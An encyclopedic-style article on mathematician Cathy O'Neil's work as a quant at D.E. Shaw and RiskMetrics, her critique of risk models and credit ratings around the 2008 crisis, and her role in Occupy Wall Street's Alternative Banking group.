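# Cathy O'Neil: from Wall Street quant to critic of mathematical models

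## A mathematician at D.E. Shaw during the 2008 financial crisis

Cathy O'Neil (born 1972) is an American mathematician and data scientist, best known for *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about the harm mathematical models can do when institutions use them to make decisions about people. She had earlier built models for investors while working in finance from 2007 to 2011, a period that included the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. She has traced her distrust of powerful institutions' use of mathematics to those years, so what she saw and how reliable her account is both matter to the larger argument.

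By her own account in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, O'Neil earned her undergraduate degree at UC Berkeley in 1994 and a PhD in number theory at Harvard in 1999. She then held two research posts at MIT before taking a tenure-track job at Barnard College in New York in 2005. She joined the hedge fund D.E. Shaw in June 2007 and left in May 2009 (June, according to one of her blog posts). She then worked for the risk firm RiskMetrics and, according to the World Science Festival's *Cathy O'Neil*, left finance in 2011 to become a data scientist at New York start-ups.

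### From number theory to futures

O'Neil has consistently given much the same reason for leaving academia. In a January 2012 interview for *The Financial Crisis*, a Frontline series on American public television, she said that feedback on her work came slowly and depended too much on whether colleagues liked her or thought her field important. She wanted a measure she could understand, and at a hedge fund the measure was money. In *Math in Business*, a talk to MIT students, O'Neil (2011) said her last number theory paper was still waiting for publication four years after she had left the field. Burton (2016) reported in *The Rithm Is Gonna Get You* that the new job also paid three times as much.

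A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. David Shaw, a former computer science professor, founded D.E. Shaw in 1988, and by the start of 2009 the firm managed $30 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *The Power of Six*. It was famous for its quants, people who use statistics and mathematics to predict markets or measure financial risk. O'Neil became a quant in the group that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In March, an airline might use one to fix the price of the fuel it will need in June. A trader who expects oil prices to rise can buy the same contract and sell it before June without taking delivery of the oil. O'Neil tried to forecast the prices of futures on crude oil, bonds and stock indices, usually a day or a week ahead.

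O'Neil's work involved writing code. She explained in the *Notices* that an idea about the economy became a model only once she had put it into a form she could test on data. The text survives in an edited copy, *A View on the Transition from Academia To Finance*, which ankitsambyal (2012) posted on a blog. Models that passed the tests went into a large program that determined what to trade and when. About one week in thirteen, O'Neil was on call around the clock to keep the program running.

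O'Neil was looking for very small patterns, and a forecaster who works by the week has little data for finding them. Ten years of weekly prices give 520 observations. A correlation estimated from them has a standard error of about 1/√520, or 0.044, so a true correlation of 0.03 between a signal and the following week's price change would be hard to distinguish from noise. Older prices add observations, but from a market that may no longer exist. Real patterns also tend to fade once people trade on them. If oil usually rose on Tuesdays, traders would buy on Mondays, and the rise would move to Monday. O'Neil told Frontline that prediction had been really easy for quants in the 1980s and pretty easy in the 1990s, and that every model lost signal over time.

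### August 2007

The crisis that hit D.E. Shaw began in the American housing market. Lenders had made large numbers of home loans to people with weak credit, and banks had pooled the loans into mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors from the borrowers' repayments. Investors relied on credit ratings, which are agencies' grades of how likely a borrower or bond is to fail to pay, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous. Some investors also held credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that work like insurance against a bond's default. The insurer AIG had sold more of these than it could honor. As house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, banks became afraid to lend even to each other. On September 7, 2008, the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers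 filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and within two days the Federal Reserve had put $85 billion into rescuing AIG. A deep recession was already under way.

D.E. Shaw first ran into trouble in August 2007, more than a year before Lehman fell, when O'Neil had been there for two months. She wrote about it in 2011 on her blog, Mathbabe, in three posts titled "Working with Larry Summers", after the economist who worked part-time at the firm. O'Neil (2011), in *Working with Larry Summers (part 3)*, recalled that the equities group sold off its holdings in a panic. It lost money on trading costs, and more because other investors were getting out of similar positions at the same time. Staff called the episode "the kerfuffle". O'Neil thought the word reflected a habit of treating each shock as a curious exception in a system that was basically sound.

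Her description of the event largely agrees with the best-known study of it. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, examined the week of August 6, when some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30%. Most of these funds were "market neutral", meaning they bet equal dollar amounts on some stocks to rise and on others to fall, so that a move in the whole market should have cancelled out. To see what had gone wrong without access to any fund's secrets, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type, which each day buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. If R_i is yesterday's return on stock i, R_m the average return and N the number of stocks, the weight on stock i is −(R_i − R_m)/N. The weights add up to zero, which makes the strategy neutral.

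The simulation lost money in the same week as the real funds. Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to one large fund that suddenly closed out a portfolio of this kind, probably because losses on credit had left it short of cash. Its selling pushed down the stocks that similar funds owned, and its buying pushed up the stocks they were betting against. Those funds lost on both sides and cut their own positions, which spread the losses further. Much of the price movement reversed on Friday, August 10, too late to help anyone who had already sold. In a follow-up also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions to date a first, smaller sell-off to August 1 and the main one to the morning of August 6.

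D.E. Shaw's main fund fell about 5% that month, its worst result up to then, Institutional Investor reported. "Kerfuffle" is a defensible word for a loss of that size, especially since Khandani and Lo found no lasting breakdown in the strategies themselves. But they also concluded that the shock had come from an unrelated market, and that hedge funds had become more tightly connected than anyone had noticed. O'Neil thought her colleagues missed this warning. Her bosses did not miss it entirely, and the firm afterwards gave much more weight to how different investments fall together in a panic.

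### The Rainbow Room and the fall of Lehman

In the following months (O'Neil could not remember exactly when), D.E. Shaw invited its staff to the Rainbow Room in Rockefeller Center to hear Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and two former Treasury Secretaries, Larry Summers and Robert Rubin, who was by then at Citigroup. Near the end, Greenspan warned that anyone holding collateralized mortgage obligations, a type of mortgage-backed security, faced serious losses. O'Neil remembered that Rubin said nothing and looked uncomfortable. She sensed smugness in the room, because the firm had already got rid of its riskier ones. She compared the audience to gamblers in an illegal poker game who hear about a police raid a few minutes early and slip out the back. By her account, the firm had judged mortgages correctly, but it troubled her that people who could see the danger felt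 clever for seeing it.

When Lehman Brothers collapsed, it held a stake in D.E. Shaw. It had announced the purchase of 20% of the firm's top-level management entities in March 2007 (Lehman Brothers, 2007). When Lehman's estate sold the stake, the D. E. Shaw group (2015) described it as a passive economic interest, which gave its owner a share of the profits but no part in running the firm. O'Neil also remembered Lehman as one of the firm's major brokers, and a failed broker can trap its clients' money. But according to Institutional Investor, D.E. Shaw had moved assets away from banks it thought fragile and had little left at Lehman by the time of the bankruptcy. Its main fund lost 8% to 9% in 2008, while an index of similar funds lost 20.3%.

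So the calm that O'Neil found strange had some basis. She partly conceded this in 2011, when she wrote that her colleagues "were essentially right not to worry", since the government had propped up the system without rebuilding it. While lending between banks was frozen, a joke went round the office that the markets needed only "magic liquidity dust". O'Neil had heard that the joke came from Summers, but said this might be wrong.

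She told Frontline about a lunch with other quants, most of them junior, at which she predicted that ordinary people would need at least ten years to recover. The others predicted two at most. She placed this lunch after Lehman's fall and before the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the rescue came eight days before the bankruptcy. The blog posts similarly misdate Greenspan's departure from the Federal Reserve to the end of 2006, when he had left that January. Such errors are ordinary in someone speaking from memory three years later and hardly affect the reliability of what she says people told her, but they are a reason to take dates and sequences from other sources.

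### "Dumb money"

O'Neil thought the phrase "dumb money" revealed the most about the firm. In *Working with Larry Summers (part 2)*, she explained it as the money of large funds whose managers trade in predictable ways. Some balance their books every Friday afternoon or at the end of each month, and others have rules that require them to hold certain things. A quant who can predict the trade can make it first, let the fund's buying push the price up, and sell at the top.

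Suppose a pension fund must buy 1,000,000 shares of a company by the end of the quarter, and its managers always wait until the last few days to buy. A trader who has noticed this buys 200,000 shares beforehand. The fund's buying then raises the price, and the trader sells at a gain of 40 cents a share, or $80,000. If the trader's early buying also raised the fund's average price by 8 cents a share, the fund pays an extra $80,000, which comes out of its members' retirement savings.

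O'Neil's last project at D.E. Shaw was, in her words, "a way of collecting dumb money from pension funds". She had accepted the job thinking of hedge funds as scavengers at worst, but she could not see this project as even morally neutral, and she quit. She has kept the details vague and did not know whether the firm ever used the model, so her account is evidence that the firm was willing to try such a project, but not that any pension fund lost money. It is also unclear whose idea the project was. O'Neil worked on a couple of Summers's ideas and met with him, but she does not say that this was one of them.

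"As far as I know, nothing illegal ever happened," O'Neil told Frontline. She called the practice front-running, which strictly means a broker's abuse of a client's confidential order, but she described forecasting the trades of funds that anyone could study. In a 2013 interview for an Israeli newspaper, she told the journalist Tali Shamir that when she asked colleagues why they should take people's money just because they were smarter, they always answered that they were doing nothing illegal.

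One reader disagreed in a comment under the blog post, blaming well-paid pension managers who don't bother to learn how to trade cheaply and comparing them to shoppers who pay department-store prices for things they could buy for less online. There is some truth in this, but shoppers spend their own money. O'Neil was worried about pension savers, who neither choose the trading schedule nor see what it costs them.

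### Do predictable trades cost pension funds money?

A more serious objection is that the trader in the example may be helping the fund. The result depends on those 8 cents. The trader is also selling when the fund badly needs sellers. If the extra 200,000 shares lower the fund's average price by 3 cents from what it would have paid without the trader, the fund saves $30,000. The trader can still profit at the expense of whoever sold too cheaply beforehand. The trader's gain therefore doesn't prove that the fund lost money, though O'Neil infers the loss directly from the gain.

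Economic theory allows both outcomes. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a large investor who has to sell while others know it. The price is p = μ − λ(S − X), where μ is the asset's expected long-run value, S the total supply and X the amount that big traders hold. Slower, long-term investors must hold the rest, and each extra unit they absorb lowers the price by λ. A forced sale reduces X. If other big traders sell at the same time, X drops faster, the price falls further than it needed to, and they buy back cheaply while the forced seller gets less. A forced purchase works the same way in reverse. The damage is worst when only a few traders exploit the forced trade. By contrast, in Admati and Pfleiderer's older theory of "sunshine trading", an investor who announces a trade in advance gets a better price because the news attracts people willing to take the other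 side.

The most relevant test comes from O'Neil's own market, in the middle of her time there. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, studied the United States Oil Fund, which tracked the price of crude oil by holding futures. Every month, on dates published on its website, the fund had to sell the contracts that were about to expire and buy later ones. Bessembinder and colleagues found little or no sign of predatory trading in regulators' records of individual trading accounts for the twelve monthly switches from March 2008 to February 2009, although one trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from the switches was "like taking candy from a baby". On the days of the switch, more accounts offered to trade, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Many traders sold the expiring contract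 early and bought it back as the fund sold, which cushioned the price.

This is good evidence that anticipating a big fund's trades doesn't always hurt it, but it does not fully clear the traders O'Neil worked with. The oil fund still paid about 0.25% per switch, or 3% a year, because prices moved against it before it traded. Bessembinder and colleagues also found that the market recovered unusually quickly, with the temporary effect of a burst of orders almost gone within one to three minutes. They accept that predatory traders can do harm where prices recover slowly, or where those traders act very close in time to the fund. Nobody outside D.E. Shaw knows which kind of market the pension project was meant for.

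*Trading Before a Committed Rebalance* (2026) derives eμm − km² as the change in an institution's cost when others trade ahead of it. μ is the expected size of the institution's trade, m is the amount the anticipators have already bought, and e measures the effect of the first unit they buy. The second term, km², is what the institution saves by adapting its own early trading to their presence. If e is positive, a small amount of anticipation raises the cost and a large amount can lower it. An institution that sticks to its old plan pays the full first term without that saving. The managers O'Neil described, who did nothing until the last three days of the quarter, sound much more like that institution.

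Most studies still agree with Bessembinder, as *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) acknowledges, but that paper presents an exception. Leveraged ETFs promise a multiple of each day's return, which forces them to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, so a trader who pushes the price can make the forced trade larger. For ordinary pension funds, the best estimate of the cost comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, by Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025). They estimate that the routine trades that keep stocks and bonds in fixed proportions cost about $16 billion a year, or $200 per American household, and note that some traders profit by trading first. The share of the $16 billion that goes to those traders is unknown, and their profit is not guaranteed. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) cites press reports that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium, which specialize in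 trading around index changes, made about $3.7 billion in June 2026 after losing about $900 million in early 2025. The June figure covers several rebalancing events, including the quarter-end rebalancing of portfolios that hold more than one type of asset.

O'Neil was right that rigid trading rules cost savers money and that clever firms collect some of it. The evidence doesn't fully support her comparison of hedge funds to leeches, at least for markets as heavily traded as oil futures.

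### How far to trust her account

O'Neil's criticism of D.E. Shaw is harder to rely on because she had earlier praised the firm highly. In her *Notices* article, written after a few months there, she said that the hours were reasonable (about nine and a half a day), that hardly anyone wanted to leave, and that the firm had the stated goal of doing what is right. She took the "potentially corruptive power of money" seriously but thought people could resist it, partly by giving some of their pay to charity. In her 2011 posts, she described the same workplace as driven by fear and contempt for outsiders.

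Part of the explanation is that D.E. Shaw's lawyers vetted the article. It is unclear how much they changed, because O'Neil has given two accounts. In June, O'Neil (2011) wrote in *Working with Larry Summers (part 1)* that they had vetted it "infinitely" and "removed a bunch of stuff". She had won only one fight, to say that successful people in finance become "rich" rather than "wealthy", and the reposted text does have "rich". Three months later, a reader asked whether the editors were responsible for the cheerful tone. O'Neil replied that they had edited the piece, "but not really so much". She said she had been more positive near the beginning, when she was still learning the craft. The second account deserves more weight on tone, since O'Neil was giving up a convenient excuse. It also fits the timing, because she wrote the article before she had seen either Lehman's fall or the pension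 project.

O'Neil has also exaggerated her stories slightly in retelling them. In the 2011 post, one colleague from Eastern Europe tells her that his grandparents were coal miners and that he wants nobody in his family to be one again. In the Frontline interview a few months later, she describes this as an answer she often got. Her generalization about fearful, hungry quants may still be fair, but it rests on fewer conversations than she suggests in the interview.

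There is little direct testimony from the other side. One of the readers who translated the Shamir interview for the blog had worked at D.E. Shaw in the mid to late 1990s and claimed "a different take on that experience". The reader gave no details and was describing a much smaller firm a decade earlier. O'Neil's own remarks are better evidence in the firm's favor. She told Frontline that D.E. Shaw was about as nice as Wall Street got, and she kept many friends there. She also reported that Summers, notorious for his remarks about women in mathematics, treated her no differently for being the only woman among some fifty quants.

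Her reasons for leaving were also mixed. She told her blog's readers that she left "partly" because the work felt immoral. She told Frontline that the firm had also hired too many quants too quickly and that she felt she was on a sinking ship. It later laid off many of the people who had arrived with her. These other reasons don't make her moral objection insincere. She applied to regulators, including the Federal Reserve, but heard nothing back, so she joined RiskMetrics, which measured risk for the banks.

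## Mortgage ratings and the work at RiskMetrics

The collapse of mortgage-backed securities had already damaged O'Neil's trust in mathematics before she went to measure risk for the banks. She worked in futures, so she watched the collapse from outside. In *Don’t trust that algorithm*, a 2016 interview with The Harvard Gazette, she called the securities "a mathematical lie". She said their sellers implied that statistics had shown them to be safe, when no such evidence existed. She also said the statisticians behind the models worked for companies that sold ratings "they didn’t even believe in themselves", and she singled out Moody's for putting pressure on its mathematicians.

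O'Neil alleged dishonesty as well as bad modeling. The two need different evidence, because a rating can turn out to be badly wrong even if the analyst who gave it believed every number.

### How wrong were the ratings?

Banks usually divided a pool of mortgages into slices, or tranches. For example, if the bottom tranche absorbs losses up to 5% of the pool and the middle tranche absorbs the next 5%, investors in the top tranche lose nothing until the pool's losses exceed 10%. The top tranche can therefore deserve AAA, the highest rating, even if many borrowers have weak credit. In a typical subprime deal, the agencies gave AAA to between 80% and 95% of the bonds.

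The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks collected them from many pools and repackaged them as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies rated most of these new bonds AAA too. Suppose a CDO holds the middle tranches of 100 pools like the one above, and its AAA investors are safe until the CDO has lost 20% of its value. If ten pools lose 10% each, the CDO loses a tenth of its value and the AAA investors lose nothing. If all 100 pools lose 10%, every middle tranche is worthless, and so is the whole CDO, even though the top tranches of the original pools have lost nothing. The AAA rating on a CDO therefore depended on mortgages across the country not defaulting together, and in 2007 they began to.

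Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. In its final report, the commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

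However, a downgrade is only a change of opinion, and investors lose money when the payments stop. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) collected payment records for about 143,000 mortgage securities without government backing. The AAA bonds issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013, and the subprime AAA bonds did particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig accept that even these losses were far larger than anyone should expect from an AAA bond. They also left out CDOs, which they agree were misrated much more severely. O'Neil's claim that there was nothing behind the ratings is therefore too strong for the original bonds, but fairly close to the truth for the CDOs.

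### Did the agencies believe them?

There is good evidence that business considerations affected the ratings. Carl Levin said in a US Senate statement that the three leading agencies doubled their yearly revenue to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex products. Senator Levin's investigators found internal emails in which agency staff acknowledged that their ratings would not "hold", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*.

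Both big agencies later settled with the US Justice Department and groups of states. Standard & Poor's (S&P) paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and acknowledged that it had considered its relationships with the banks when deciding whether to update its CDO model. Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 and acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some securities without publishing the change. Neither company admitted breaking the law. The settlements support O'Neil's account of commercial pressure, but they don't show what the statisticians believed.

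She went further in a 2011 post on Mathbabe, writing that nobody in the mortgage industry really thought the tranches were risk-free and that they knew they were passing the risk on to someone else. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some of the biggest firms, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG, "had believed their own models" and kept the supposedly safest parts of the CDOs, on which they took enormous losses. Individual bankers may have known better and said nothing because of their bonuses. Still, if everyone in the industry had known the ratings were false, these firms would hardly have kept so many of the bonds.

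### What RiskMetrics sold

RiskMetrics grew out of J.P. Morgan, which published its method for measuring risk in 1994 and spun the business off in 1998. Hedge funds, banks and pension funds sent it their portfolios every day and got back an overnight assessment. O'Neil told Frontline that regulators required big banks to use an outside risk vendor. Traders who measure their own risk have an incentive to understate it.

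O'Neil joined hoping to do some good. In Mathbabe's *Quantitative risk management* (2011), she reasoned that anyone who builds a better risk model can at least argue that they are improving the world, while someone who knowingly builds a bad one makes the world more dangerous. Within months the company put her in charge of "risk methodology", which meant thinking about how to quantify risk and why.

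The standard measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a stated share of days, such as 99%. For example, if a $1 billion portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1%, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on only 1% of days. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 × 1% × $1 billion, or about $23 million. The owner should expect a bigger loss on two or three trading days a year, but VaR does not show how much bigger.

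Volatility changes, so the estimate needs constant updating. The RiskMetrics formula for daily data was:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

Variance is volatility squared. If the portfolio in the example falls 5% in a day, the new variance is 0.94 × 0.01² + 0.06 × 0.05² = 0.000244. The new volatility is the square root of that, 1.56%, which raises the VaR on a $1 billion portfolio to about $36 million. When O'Neil explained the method on her blog, she used a decay factor of 0.97 instead of 0.94. With 0.97, old returns take 23 days to lose half their weight, rather than 11. The same 5% fall would raise volatility only to 1.31% and VaR to $30.5 million. A bank could report noticeably lower risk by choosing a different decay factor.

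The normal distribution is an even bigger problem. With a volatility of 1%, it implies that a 5% fall should happen about once in 14,000 years. O'Neil recalled that Goldman Sachs had spoken during the crisis of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", as though nobody could have foreseen them. She pointed out that such moves are only that unlikely if returns are normal and independent. Real markets have "fat tails", meaning many more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, and those days come in clusters. After a long calm, a model that uses only the last few weeks of data will therefore underestimate the danger. Bookstaber, who had recently left the hedge fund Bridgewater, made the limits of VaR in a crisis a main theme of his testimony to Congress (Bookstaber, 2009).

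### Hiding risk

A trader can also exploit VaR deliberately. Suppose a position earns a little on most days and loses $500 million on 0.5% of them. Its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the $500 million losses all fall within the worst 1% of days. The position also passes the usual check on a VaR model, which is to count how often losses exceed the stated figure. Yet if the bad days occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year of 250 trading days is 71%. Humphreys warned energy companies in *How to spot a VaR cheat* that their traders could use weaknesses in VaR to appear to be taking no risk.

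O'Neil argued in Mathbabe's *We’re not just predicting the future, we’re causing the future* (2012) that companies would find ways to hide risk as soon as regulators settled on one version of VaR, such as the 95% level with a decay factor of 0.97. She wanted regulators to require results for a range of levels and decay factors. This would expose the risk in the position above, since its 99.9% VaR is $500 million, although a trader could respond with a position whose large losses are even rarer.

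A reader who worked at a bank replied that his employer already tested its models this way: "We’re not complete idiots, you know". O'Neil told him that the next step was to stop pretending returns were normal and to consider that trading partners might fail. He said the bank already adjusted for non-normal returns, though not very cleverly, and ran separate stress tests on its trading partners, but usually lacked the data to work out how the two risks were correlated.

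O'Neil also helped build RiskMetrics software that banks' wealth managers used to plan their clients' retirements. It was easier to misuse than her other product there because, although its simulations were impressive, the banks supplied the assumptions about future returns and risk. For example, $100,000 invested for 30 years grows to about $432,000 at 5% a year and $1.33 million at 9%. O'Neil wrote in *We don't need more complicated models, we need to stop lying with our models* (Mathbabe, 2013) that wealth managers entered "absolutely ridiculous assumptions" and that she had no way to stop them. One reader suggested writing code to reject any stock return above 50%. That limit would still have allowed the 9% assumption, and a tighter one would have meant overruling the customer.

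### Pricing a default

O'Neil also worked on the company's model for credit default swaps, the insurance-like contracts that had ruined AIG, and regularly consulted the head trader at one of the biggest CDS desks. Her 2011 post on recovery rates describes a difficulty with these models. The buyer of a CDS pays a yearly price, *s*, as a share of the amount insured. If the bond defaults, the seller pays the part that bondholders cannot recover, 1 − *R*, where *R* is the recovery rate. When the yearly probability of default is *p*, the expected payout is *p*(1 − *R*). Setting this equal to the price gives

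*p* ≈ *s* / (1 − *R*)

Suppose a CDS costs 3% a year. With a recovery rate of 40%, the implied probability of default is 3% / 0.60, or 5%. With a recovery rate of 63%, which O'Neil used in an example, it is 3% / 0.37, or about 8%. These estimates are rough and usually too high, because sellers also charge for taking on the risk. She wrote that people often assumed 40% even when they had no reason to believe it. Good data on recoveries were scarce, and a modeler could report a very different probability of default from the same market price by changing the assumed recovery rate.

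The expected loss is 3% a year in both cases, so it matters which quantity a model measures. O'Neil used this distinction to explain why S&P had just downgraded US government debt while Moody's had not. S&P's ratings measured the probability of default, and a political standoff could conceivably make the government miss a payment. Moody's measured the expected loss, which would be close to zero because investors would almost certainly get their money in the end.

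### Why she left

MSCI, best known for its stock indices, bought RiskMetrics in 2010 for about $1.55 billion, and O'Neil left early the following year. In her first published explanation, in June 2011, she said that the job "kind of rocked" but that the new owner did not offer her a similar position.

In January 2012, O'Neil told Frontline that she had left the company "in disgust". It sent banks a risk report every day, and she had begun to wonder whether anyone read them. Sometimes, she said, "something would be broken" and nobody would notice, though she declined to give details. She thought the banks had stopped caring because the government had already bailed them out, and that even a risk officer who saw trouble coming usually lacked the power to stop it. In the 2016 interview, she said she had produced a better CDS model and nobody wanted it, "because nobody actually wants to know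 what their risk is."

These reasons are compatible, and people often say less about a former employer just after leaving. But the later accounts are also more useful to a critic of the industry, and she is the only source for the story of the unwanted model. She has not said publicly what made the model better or who turned it down. In a later BloombergQuint column, *Maybe This Financial System Can’t Be Fixed*, she said that "a few years" of work on credit-derivative models had taught her the problem was "politics, not math", though she had spent less than two years at the company.

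She also had not given up on better models when she left. In June 2011, she wanted regulators to collect the full portfolio of every major bank and hedge fund each night. The regulators could then list possible disasters, such as a Greek default, and model how losses would spread as funds were forced to sell. She rejected the objection that this would be too much work, because the firms already sent their portfolios to companies like RiskMetrics. Two years later, she argued that more complicated models would only make lying easier.

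Independent evidence supports part of her account of the banks. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that owning $40 billion of highly rated mortgage bonds would "not in any way have excited my attention". The commission concluded that financial firms had too often let models replace judgment and that "risk management became risk justification".

The best-documented case is from 2012, the year after she left, when JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, known as the "whale" trades. In a passage that O'Neil quoted on Mathbabe, a Senate subcommittee reported that the office had breached all five of its risk limits for sustained periods. Managers knew and let the breaches continue, raised the limits or changed the risk measures. One new VaR model was expected to cut the office's reported risk by 44%. The bank's regulator heard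 about this in advance and raised no concerns.

This strongly supports her view that risk staff lacked power, but people at JPMorgan certainly read the numbers before overriding them. The problems also included a calculation error as well as dishonesty. A reader of the post quoted JPMorgan's own investigation, which found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. This probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered VaR. O'Neil had used the case to argue that better VaR models wouldn't help, but a correct spreadsheet would have helped a little, at least until someone found another way to lower the number.

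### The Gaussian copula

In 2012, O'Neil considered why banks keep using models that their own experts distrust. The subject of O’Neil, in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, was the Gaussian copula, a formula for how defaults move together. In its simplest form, each borrower *i* has a hidden score

*X*ᵢ = √ρ *M* + √(1 − ρ) *Z*ᵢ

where *M* is a factor that affects everyone, such as the state of the economy, and *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the bell curve. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a certain threshold, and ρ determines how closely the scores are correlated. Suppose two bonds each have a 5% chance of default. If ρ is zero, both default 0.25% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. For a large CDO, a modest error in ρ can make a top tranche look safe when it isn't.

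O'Neil was responding to research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, who had interviewed quants about the formula. They looked for a "model dope", their term for someone who unthinkingly believes a model's output, and didn't find one. The quants knew that the formula was too simple. Banks kept it partly because it reduced a table of correlations to a single number, which traders at different banks could use to talk to each other. It also let traders record the expected profit from a deal on the day they made it. Anyone who wanted to switch would have had to persuade accountants and auditors.

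None of this surprised O'Neil. She wrote that quants rarely had real power, and that once they had built something useful, other people took it over who understood models well enough to see how to game them. She didn't excuse the quants, few of whom had objected, "partly because they were paid really well not to". But she thought more courage from them would achieve little unless the power structure also changed.

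Yves Smith, who republished the essay on her blog Naked Capitalism, offered a less sinister explanation in her introduction. She wrote that decision-makers dislike ambiguity and want simple rules, and cited the popularity of VaR as an example. She also warned against blaming the formula for the whole crisis, since banks had not used it to create CDOs out of mortgage bonds. However, MacKenzie and Spears name the credit rating agencies, alongside the investment banks, as its main users. When a reader insisted that the purpose of such models was theft, Smith replied that incompetence was often enough to explain them. The partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management continued to believe in their models even after the fund collapsed in 1998.

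O'Neil partly agrees with Smith, since the first reason her essay gives for building models is "to simplify a businessman’s day". The wish for one easy number explains well why the copula caught on. It explains less well why banks kept using a formula that their quants knew to be flawed, and on this point the profits that traders could record on the first day support O'Neil's view. Smith also cited O'Connor & Associates, a trading firm run by quants that had once been her client. It traded for its own account and constantly updated its models. Her point was that not everyone who uses a financial model is out to cheat customers, but the example also fits O'Neil's argument that it matters who is in charge.

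## The Alternative Banking group of Occupy Wall Street

O'Neil had been out of finance for about half a year when Occupy Wall Street began on September 17, 2011. Protesters camped in Zuccotti Park, near the New York Stock Exchange, to object to economic inequality and the political power of banks. Police cleared the park two months later, but many of the movement's working groups kept meeting elsewhere.

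A friend in finance who walked through the park on his way to work told O'Neil about the Occupy camp, and she went to see it. She told Frontline that she became seriously involved only after hearing a reporter ask a protester what they would change about the financial system. The protester wanted to ban short selling, which O'Neil had defended on her blog a few weeks earlier. Her first thought was that the protester was ignorant, but she then decided she would rather join the protesters and argue with them than dismiss them.

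### Short selling and the charge of ignorance

A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $50 and buys it back at $35 makes $15, minus the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $70 instead, the short seller loses $20. During Europe's debt crisis in August 2011, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium had bans on shorting financial stocks.

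O'Neil considered the bans purely political. In mathbabe's *Should short selling be banned?* (2011), she explained that hedge funds often short one bank's stock to offset their holding in another. Other investors short a company because they have found fraud in its accounts, and she wanted people to have a reason to look for fraud. Without short sellers, prices also take longer to reflect bad news, as in a housing market where owners who paid $400,000 refuse to sell for $350,000. She cited Andrew Lo, co-author of the study of August 2007, who likened a ban to taking heart patients off the monitor to avoid worrying the doctors. She was more open to restricting credit default swaps, perhaps by allowing only a bond's owners to insure it.

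One reader asked how Enron and WorldCom had kept their share prices high for so long if short sellers were good at finding fraud. It's a fair question, but a ban would hardly have exposed those companies sooner. The research mostly supports O'Neil. *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues) found that financial institutions covered by bans in the subprime and eurozone crises became more volatile and more likely to default, relative to those not covered. Stork's (2016) results on the 2011 European ban were more mixed. Option prices implied a greater risk of sudden jumps in the stocks covered by the ban, but the risk of trouble spreading between them fell after the announcement.

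Critics often said that the protesters didn't understand finance. O'Neil replied that hardly anyone did, since people in the industry knew only their own corner of it. In September 2011, she recalled on Mathbabe that central bank economists and the heads of international banks at a Columbia Business School conference had been "about as incoherent as these protesters" about what to change. She also thought it reasonable to treat the system as a black box and judge it by its results, since a graduate with large debts and no job could see that something was wrong. This is a good defense of the protest, but it doesn't help anyone choose a remedy, and the protester who wanted to ban short selling had arguably chosen a bad one. O'Neil responded by trying to teach. Her first attempt, in October, came to little because the organizer wasn't there and the drumming was too loud, so she handed out flyers.

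### Bankers at Occupy

A few days later, as she reported in mathbabe's *Alternative Banking System* (2011), O'Neil received an invitation to a working group run by Carne Ross, a former British diplomat. Between 30 and 40 people came to the first meeting in his office, and about 60 to the second. Many worked at banks, hedge funds or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The group was now too big for the office, and its members had different goals. Ross's half hoped to build a new banking system, starting with a single bank. O'Neil ran the other half, which wanted to reform the existing system and became known as Alt Banking.

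The anthropologist Appel took part in the reform group from January to June 2012 and described it in *Occupy Wall Street and the Economic Imagination*, an ethnography published in 2014. About twenty people met on Sunday afternoons in a seminar room at Columbia University's economics department. They discussed topics that members had proposed in advance, often in smaller groups that then reported back, and finished by assigning tasks. These ranged from finding a software developer to building puppets of MF Global, a failed broker that had lost track of its customers' money.

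Members had worked at Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, Moody's, D.E. Shaw and RiskMetrics, among other firms. The group also included labor activists, retirees and a professional figure skater. Most were women, and many of the men were gay. O'Neil thought that being outsiders had kept them from fully absorbing Wall Street's way of thinking and had led them to Occupy.

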